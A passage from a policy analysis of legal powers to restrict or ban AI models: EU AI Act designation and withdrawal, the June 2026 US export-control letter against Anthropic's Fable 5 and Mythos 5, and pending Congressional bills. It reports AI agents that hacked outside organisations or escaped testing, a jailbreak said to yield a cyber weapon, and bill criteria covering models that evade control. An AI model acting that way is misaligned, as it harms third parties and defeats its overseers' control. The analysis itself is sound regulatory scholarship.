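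Model A's developer can therefore keep A on the market after 1 June. If it has released the weights under an open-source licence, it loses open-source developers' exemptions from some paperwork, but it doesn't have to take down the download page. A model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 doesn't have to comply until 2 August 2027. The Commission treats later versions from the same large training run by the same provider as the same model, so a product launched today could still benefit from the delay.

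These rules apply only to providers. An employer that buys its staff access to a model already on the EU market doesn't have to check whether the model complies. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The hospital running Model B would probably have no duties under this part of the Act.

### Restriction, withdrawal and fines

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission has a separate power to request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would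 deal with the problem, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

As worded, the Commission's power to request a model's withdrawal does not depend on designation. The Commission could request the withdrawal of a model it had never designated, and it could designate a model for years without requesting its withdrawal. By contrast, when DEA puts a drug in schedule I, it both classifies the drug and makes almost all dealing in it illegal. Because the Commission's two decisions are separate, it can classify models generously. A company whose model is designated by mistake has to do some testing and reporting but doesn't lose its product.

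A withdrawal would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would not affect copies of A's weights that people had already downloaded.

The Act calls these orders requests, but the European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous financial year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for failing to provide requested information or access to a model for an evaluation, giving misleading answers, or breaking its other duties under the Act.

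To fine a provider, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This requirement serves part of the purpose of mens rea in a criminal statute, but negligence is enough. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The fines apply to providers as businesses, and Article 101 contains no prison sentence for an executive who ignores a withdrawal request.

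When the Commission wants to restrict a model, a recital on the legislation site Springlex also gives the provider, where needed, the procedural rights in Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. These include a statement of the grounds for the measure and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has also consulted on more detailed rules for evaluating models and imposing fines.

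The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with technical talks with providers and can use formal powers if talks aren't enough. In the first reported use of those powers, the Commission asked several developers, whom it did not name, for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

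In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. But the Commission counts internal use as putting a model on the market if, for example, it affects the rights of people in the EU, so the Act might still cover some escaped models. It would be similarly unclear whether a crime of "deploying" a listed model covered a dangerous model that escaped before its developer had deployed it.

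The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, does not appear to have changed this system. The Commission's consolidated text marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none in Articles 51, 52, 93 or 101. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the package took effect on 27 July 2026, delaying duties for high-risk AI systems and adding new prohibited practices.

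### How EU courts have treated similar designations

EU courts have not yet reviewed the designation of an AI model, but they have reviewed designations of large internet platforms under two other laws. In all three main cases, the General Court, which hears most challenges by companies to Commission decisions, ruled for the Commission.

*ByteDance v Commission* (2024) is the closest parallel. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes certain thresholds for financial size and number of users. The company can try to rebut this presumption with sufficiently substantiated arguments that, exceptionally, it isn't one. The AI Act words its own exception almost identically. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, argued that most of its market value came from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms. The court held that ByteDance had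 not done enough to rebut the presumption, since TikTok had grown quickly to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU and its users were very engaged.

That law requires the Commission to investigate arguments further only if they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Article 52 doesn't contain that word, so an AI developer might have a slightly easier task, but it would still have to demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risk.

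The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), an online fashion retailer disputed the Commission's count of its users. Zalando sells its own goods as well as those of other businesses, and only the second activity made it a platform. It put the relevant audience at about 30 million, but it could not tell which of its more than 83 million users had seen the other businesses' offers. The court allowed the Commission to count them all. An AI developer with poor records of its training runs could face a similar problem if it tried to prove that it had stayed below 10^25 operations.

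In *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025), Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing that the extra duties for very large platforms violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court accepted that the duties could be expensive and interfere with that freedom, but found the interference justified by the risks that platforms of that size may pose. The court gave the legislature wide discretion in deciding where those risks lie.

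All three companies challenged designations based on numerical thresholds. Their cases are less useful for predicting how a court would treat a designation based on an overall assessment of the Annex XIII criteria, where the Commission would have to explain a judgement and not just a count. The platforms were also resisting rules on how they ran their services. A court would have to weigh a complete ban or a prison sentence differently, because either would interfere much more with the developer's rights.

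Challenging an EU decision in court doesn't normally suspend it. ByteDance asked the court to suspend its designation while the case continued, and the court's president refused. Amazon won a temporary suspension of one duty, to publish a database of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed it in March 2024. ByteDance had a judgment within about eight months because the court used an expedited procedure, while Zalando and Amazon waited more than two years for theirs.

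### The EU's drug annex

The EU's closest equivalent to US drug scheduling is in its criminal law on drug trafficking. A 2004 law, Framework Decision 2004/757/JHA, requires member states to punish people who intentionally make, sell, transport or import drugs "without right". It excludes conduct solely for personal consumption. For the basic offences, national law must set a maximum sentence of at least one to three years in prison, and more serious cases require a higher maximum.

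Directive 2017/2103 changed the definition of "drug" in that law so that it now covers substances under the UN drug conventions and any new psychoactive substance listed in an annex. The Commission can add a substance to the annex by a delegated act, after the EU's drugs agency has assessed the risks. The Commission must consider whether use of the substance is significant or could spread, whether the harm to health is life-threatening, and social harm such as violence and crime. If neither the Parliament nor the Council blocks the addition, it takes effect, and member states that haven't already applied their criminal law to the substance have up to six months to do so.

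Isotonitazene, a powerful synthetic opioid, shows how long this takes. The drugs agency assessed it in May 2020, the Commission adopted the delegated act in September, and member states had until June 2021 to make trafficking in it a crime. Under the older procedure, in which the Council decided on each substance, member states had a year to criminalise trafficking after the decision.

The Commission's decisions therefore already widen a crime throughout most of the EU. However, the legislature wrote the offence, and national criminal law has to put each decision into effect. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a directive can't by itself create or increase a person's criminal liability. A dealer who sold isotonitazene in a country that had not yet banned it could not be imprisoned under the EU annex alone.

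### What would have to change for AI models

To make AI designation work like the drug annex, the EU would first need an offence. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its single market, while Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides a separate power over criminal law. Under Article 83, the EU can set minimum rules for listed serious cross-border crimes, including drug trafficking, terrorism and computer crime. Supplying a dangerous model is not listed, but the article also allows criminal rules that are essential to enforcing a policy the EU has already harmonised. The EU has used this power against market abuse. It seems the more likely route for AI, and the legislature would have to show that fines under Article 101 of the AI Act were not enough.

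The legislature would then have to decide which acts to forbid, what state of mind to require and what range of penalties member states should provide. It would also have to decide whether the offence should cover only providers, as the duties in the AI Act do, or everyone in the supply chain, as the drug law does.

To follow the drug procedure, designation would need a different legal form. The Commission now applies the Annex XIII criteria in a decision about one provider's model. Under the drug procedure, it would add the model's name to an annex by delegated act, giving the Parliament and the Council a chance to object. The drug law also fixes the tests for adding a substance, whereas the AI Act lets the Commission update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act and then apply them itself. EU law reserves the essential elements of a policy for the legislature, and it would be difficult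 to argue that the grounds for criminalising a model are not essential.

The criteria would have to concern serious harm. For instance, an EU legislature could require evidence that a model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon and that other available models do not give the same help. It would also have to exclude the 10^25 presumption from the offence. Otherwise most of the world's leading models, including some that the Commission now allows on the market with extra precautions, would become illegal as soon as their developers finished training them.

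Even with all this, six months is a long delay for a downloadable model. If the Commission added model A to the annex on 1 June, some member states might not criminalise supplying it until December. The Commission could use Article 93 in the meantime to ask the developer to withdraw it, but that request would not bind anyone who had already downloaded the weights and wanted to pass them on.

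## What happened when the US government restricted two named models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had announced three days earlier. The department relied on export-control law. Because it named particular models and threatened criminal penalties, this is the closest the United States has come to a listing offence for AI. The department lifted the restriction after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

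### From release to restored access

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Constellation Research, 2026) described Mythos 5 as the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 through a separate programme called Project Glasswing.

The department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company that specified exports need a licence. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the main instruction, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access to it anywhere, including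 inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

An American citizen in Ohio could still lawfully use Fable 5. But Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the second letter lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks, according to Fortune (2026), but Axios could not establish exactly how the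 company had addressed them.

The controls ended on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Restricting two models had therefore given the government some influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

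### What the government feared

Lutnick's first letter cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence service could use, but gave no other reason for the restriction. Officials and their allies explained the decision elsewhere. The administration told Axios that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its safeguards should block, and that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

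Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites another official, who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Amazon's warning carries some weight because Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and so had a financial reason to keep quiet.

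Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the same jailbreak very differently. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before the release, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

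Anthropic and the government disagreed about the facts and about the standard for a recall. The public cannot tell who was right about the facts, because the government has published no evidence. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. It also compared Fable with models already on sale, which is the right comparison if the aim is to reduce danger. But a demonstration shows only what the tester asked for. A jailbreak that has found only trivial bugs might later find serious ones if the model behind the safeguards is much stronger than its competitors.

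### The two legal grounds

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which deals with emerging and foundational technologies "essential to the national security". Under the text on FindLaw, the President and several departments first identify these technologies. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it spreading, and they must allow a period for public notice and comment. Commerce then controls the technologies "identified" in this way, and may use interim controls, such as a letter telling one company that it needs a licence.

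On a natural reading, the department can send an interim letter only about a technology that the joint process has already identified. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction.

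Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls. He told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments do review. That may be a fair account of how BIS normally uses these letters, but it doesn't explain how the department could rely on section 4817 unless some earlier process had already identified the technology.

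The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, fits a letter to one company better. The text published by BIS allows the bureau to notify a company individually that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Officials review these licence applications with a presumption of denial, so the licence Lutnick invited Anthropic to apply for would have been hard to get.

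The trouble with this ground is that Lutnick's letter covered a Danish hospital as well as a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using this section against every foreign person. Commerce could reply that a Russian officer can easily open an account in Denmark. But the same is true of nearly every online service, so accepting that argument would turn a rule about a few named countries into a general power over American software.

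### Is using a chatbot an export?

Both grounds apply only to exports and similar transfers. Anthropic's customers sent questions to its servers and got answers back, but never received the models themselves. Lutnick's letter treated that access as an export of the model.

Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology alone is not a release either. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that cloud companies have relied on when they treat remote use of software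 as not being an export.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January 2026 and which would bring foreigners' remote use of controlled technology under the export laws. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislatures sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about existing law.

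Commerce had two possible answers. The first is that a foreign laboratory could use the replies for distillation and so obtain much of what the weights contain. The Harvard Law Review essay rebuts this by analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. The second answer, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some replies are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use hacking tools. That would better justify controlling those replies than blocking unrelated uses, such as helping a lawyer with a contract.

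The department's case was stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the weights, because copying a file of weights looks much more like a transfer of technology. Mayer Brown doubts whether existing rules covered the models even in that case, because the Trump administration had abandoned a 2025 rule that put some model weights on the control list. Rozenshtein also objects on practical grounds that the order might have kept out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

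A statute that made it an offence to deploy a listed model would avoid this argument, because it would directly forbid the conduct that concerns Congress. The statute would also cover American users, whom the export order affected only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users.

### Twenty years in prison

In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls makes it a crime to "willfully" violate the export-control law or an order issued under it. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison, the same maximum prison term as in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Civil fines can reach $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and the department can also bar a company from exporting controlled items. The department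 must offer a hearing before imposing a civil penalty.

As in drug law, Congress wrote the offence and the penalty, and an official decided which products they covered. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for foreign customers, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the company exported it without a licence and did so wilfully, which courts usually take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Wilfulness would have been easy to prove, because Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive. Proving an export would have depended on whether giving customers access counted as one. Anthropic complied at once, so no prosecutor had to prove either element.

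A letter of this kind about Model A would bind the developer who received it but not the people who had already downloaded the weights. The statute does cover people who use or transfer a controlled item knowing that someone has broken the rules, but Model A's developer broke no rules by publishing the weights before the listing.

### How the letter compares with drug scheduling

| | Permanent drug listing | Temporary drug listing | Letter of 12 June |
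| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | Eight factors in the Act | Three of the eight factors | General national-security tests, with no published standard for AI models |
| Scientific review | HHS evaluates the drug and can block the listing | HHS can comment but not block | Unpublished government assessments, with no outside veto |
| Publication | Federal Register | Federal Register | Private letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June |
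| Advance notice | Proposed rule, comments and a possible hearing | At least 30 days | None in the letter, though officials say they asked for a pause |
| Time limit | None | Two years, plus up to one more | "Until further notice" |
| Review | Hearing before the listing, then the courts | No direct suit, but a defendant can object at trial | No review under the general administrative-procedure statute |

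Temporary scheduling is the fairer comparison, because Commerce was responding to what it regarded as an urgent threat. The gap in scientific review is smaller under that comparison, though DEA must still consult another department. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and said that models are assessed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which, like BIS, answers to Lutnick.

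Congress has restricted court challenges to both procedures. The U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the export-control law from the usual rules on public rulemaking and the usual route to judicial review. Someone affected can still try to argue that the department exceeded its powers, but must find another legal basis for the suit.

The biggest differences are in publication, notice and duration. Is-informed letters are private by design, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and Commerce has regularly used them to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. Keeping a letter private is workable when one exporter has to refuse one buyer. This letter affected hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's count, and they could not read it for the first four days.

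One advantage of the letter was its speed. DEA took 21 months to impose a temporary listing on flualprazolam after first writing to HHS, whereas Commerce restricted Fable 5 on its fourth day of public release. If the government really had learned of a cyber weapon, it could not have waited 30 days. But the urgency doesn't justify leaving out a time limit, because Commerce could have included an expiry date without delaying the letter.

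The letter also had no exception for safety testers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The Next Web also describes the only known challenge to the order by a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to set the order aside and saying it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm to its business "existential", arguing that a company that loses access to the best models for a few weeks may never catch up with its competitors.

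Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. Legion further argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", such as books and films, which Congress has exempted from some trade controls. Section 4817 incorporates that exemption, so the argument could matter in a future case.

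Legion dropped the suit after access returned. One of its lawyers, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. Anthropic, which had the most to lose and the best evidence, negotiated instead of joining the suit. Commerce could therefore send the same letter to another company, and it is unclear whether that would be lawful.

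### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to set out a gentler approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified after consulting other officials.

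The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model it was building qualified. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

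This is a federal procedure for classifying individual models, but the order creates no offence based on the classification. Its only section on criminal law directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecutions under existing statutes of people who use AI for hacking. If Congress made it a crime to deploy a covered frontier model, it would have to decide whether a secret test could give developers fair notice.

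The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Critics saw the letter of 12 June as a breach of that promise. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, one complained that the administration had bypassed its own order and used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Strictly, the letter did not breach the order, because the disclaimer limits only what that section authorises and Commerce relied on a separate statute. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

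However, the letter put pressure on companies to follow the order's voluntary pathway. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow it. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company received approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot check how officials choose models or what they ask of the developers.

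### Security or retaliation?

There is a reasonable case that the government acted for security reasons. Fable's underlying model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, a company that had invested in Anthropic had warned of the danger, and officials say they tried persuasion first. They also restrained OpenAI, which makes it less likely that their only aim was to punish Anthropic. Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate concern about cybersecurity, though perhaps a misguided or disproportionate one. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank strongly critical of the administration, accepts that another government might have done the same.

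The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial but substantial. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center recounts that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, and the litigation was continuing in June. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that the government had reviewed Fable before its release, then had it disabled within a day of a company's complaint.

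Some critics think the order was a mistake whatever the motive. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argues that all software has vulnerabilities and that finding one doesn't amount to a national security crisis. That is a fair warning against overreaction, but an ordinary bug doesn't help strangers attack other people's computers.

The order's speed and secrecy fit either explanation. The best evidence against retaliation would be test results showing that Fable, once jailbroken, was clearly more dangerous than the models the government did not restrict. The four House members asked for that comparison.

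Anthropic never argued against the government having such a power. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two days before the letter, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

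## Who would decide which models to block under the bills before Congress?

The Secretary of Commerce would decide under two of the main proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act draft. A third, the MONITOR Act, would also put its regulator in the Commerce Department. Another bill would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, and the Sanders and Casar bill would set up a new Cabinet department. A draft that Anthropic circulated would leave the decision to a federal judge. A 2025 Senate bill would have the Energy Department test models but not let it reject them. Before any of these proposals, in 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill under which a new federal agency would have issued permits for the riskiest systems.

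The most detailed bill is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July and led jointly with Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan has since revised it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models and relies on outside evaluators, but unlike the July text, it wouldn't override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Their comparison doesn't cover penalties, so the penalties and procedure described below are those in the July text.

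Two stronger proposals appeared in December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on the 2nd, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by the Targeted News Service.

| Proposal | Who decides | Test | Who can change the test | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Congress, though an official can raise the size thresholds | Civil: up to $10 million a day. Criminal: up to 10 years in prison |
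| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department tests models but can't reject them | Whether the developer cooperates with testing | Congress must approve a new definition of the systems covered | Fine of at least $1 million a day, not labelled civil or criminal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Cabinet department enforces the ban | Human-level ability across many tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | Sponsors' summary doesn't say | Criminal: up to 20 years in prison. Companies: "corporate death penalty" |
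| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Government safety standards, plus an emergency power | The government, by revising its standards | Civil, according to a sponsor |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or very large losses | Congress | Presumably contempt of court |

The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The regulator would not need a list under this kind of approval regulation, so the Act doesn't fit the table.

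### Secretaries, evaluators and judges

Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. Each order would name the developer and the model, so it would list a single product.

The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary would choose, but would not need that official's agreement. Nobody would have a veto like the one HHS has over permanent drug listings. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing this kind of risk, a technical assessment using them would have to accompany the formal finding, but the Secretary could issue a first, provisional order without one.

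Private evaluators would have a smaller role. The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would report on the developer's safety practices at least every six months, and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could take no action on a referral, or act without one, much as the European Commission can with its scientific panel. A smaller company with a frontier model would not need an evaluator, but the Secretary could still block its model.

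Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order against Model A on 1 June. Its developer has until 11 June to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 11 July, and the provisional order expires on 16 July unless a final order has replaced it. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding on the facts for each renewal.

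The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used internally or released. This would solve the problem of access, but it would also give one department the power both to test models and to block them.

Anthropic's draft would give the decision to a federal court instead of the executive branch. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that Commerce would have to petition the court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or any evaluator. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

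That objection is weaker than it looks, because Commerce would have to show in its petition that the model threatened a catastrophe. The evaluators are a bigger weakness, because they would certify themselves and the labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Commerce could then go to court with little independent evidence, before a judge who would not have to defer to the department's own experts. Still, a company that had lost two models because of a private letter in June had an obvious reason to want a judge involved before the next order, and that protection would be worth having in any statute that could lead to prison.

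Other proposals would spread the power more widely. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies.

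### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The July text misprints this threshold as 10 multiplied by 26, which would cover almost any machine-learning software, but *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives the intended figure. The Secretary can block a model above the threshold only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

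The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
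- evade the control of its developer or a user

A catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". This definition covers the risk, not the harm, so a "present" risk could be any foreseeable and material risk that exists today, even if the attack itself is years away. On that reading, a model able to give serious help to a weapon-maker might qualify as soon as it was released. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but courts usually follow a statute's own definition. The drafters could settle the matter by requiring the harm, and not just the risk, to be close.

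The rules for evaluators also use this definition. When new information undermines an earlier report, an evaluator must say whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk, and the 72-hour referral depends on the same term. An ambiguity in the definition would affect both how often evaluators report such risks and what the Secretary can do about them.

A second difficulty arises if Model C can do everything that Model A can. A's developer would argue that its help with weapons is "publicly available", because anyone can get the same help from C. The Secretary would cite another clause, which excludes information only if people can already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second clause seems the better policy, since otherwise the release of one dangerous model would protect all the others. But Congress should choose between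 the two clauses before anyone risks prison over the question.

The bill requires evaluators to ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test similar to "accepted medical use" for drugs. The Secretary doesn't have to ask this before issuing an order, so a model that finds valuable antibiotics would have no special protection. The Secretary could still protect useful work by limiting an order to certain people, purposes or means of access, or to times when particular safeguards are missing. For instance, Commerce could close Model A to the general public but leave it open to research laboratories.

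Anthropic's draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but covers fewer causes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would apparently not cover a model that taught people to make nerve gas.

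Ordinarily, the SAFE AI Act draft would require a model to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could stop the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also create an emergency power, which Sara Jacobs describes in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months, so the government would have a way to stop models while it was still building the system for testing them.

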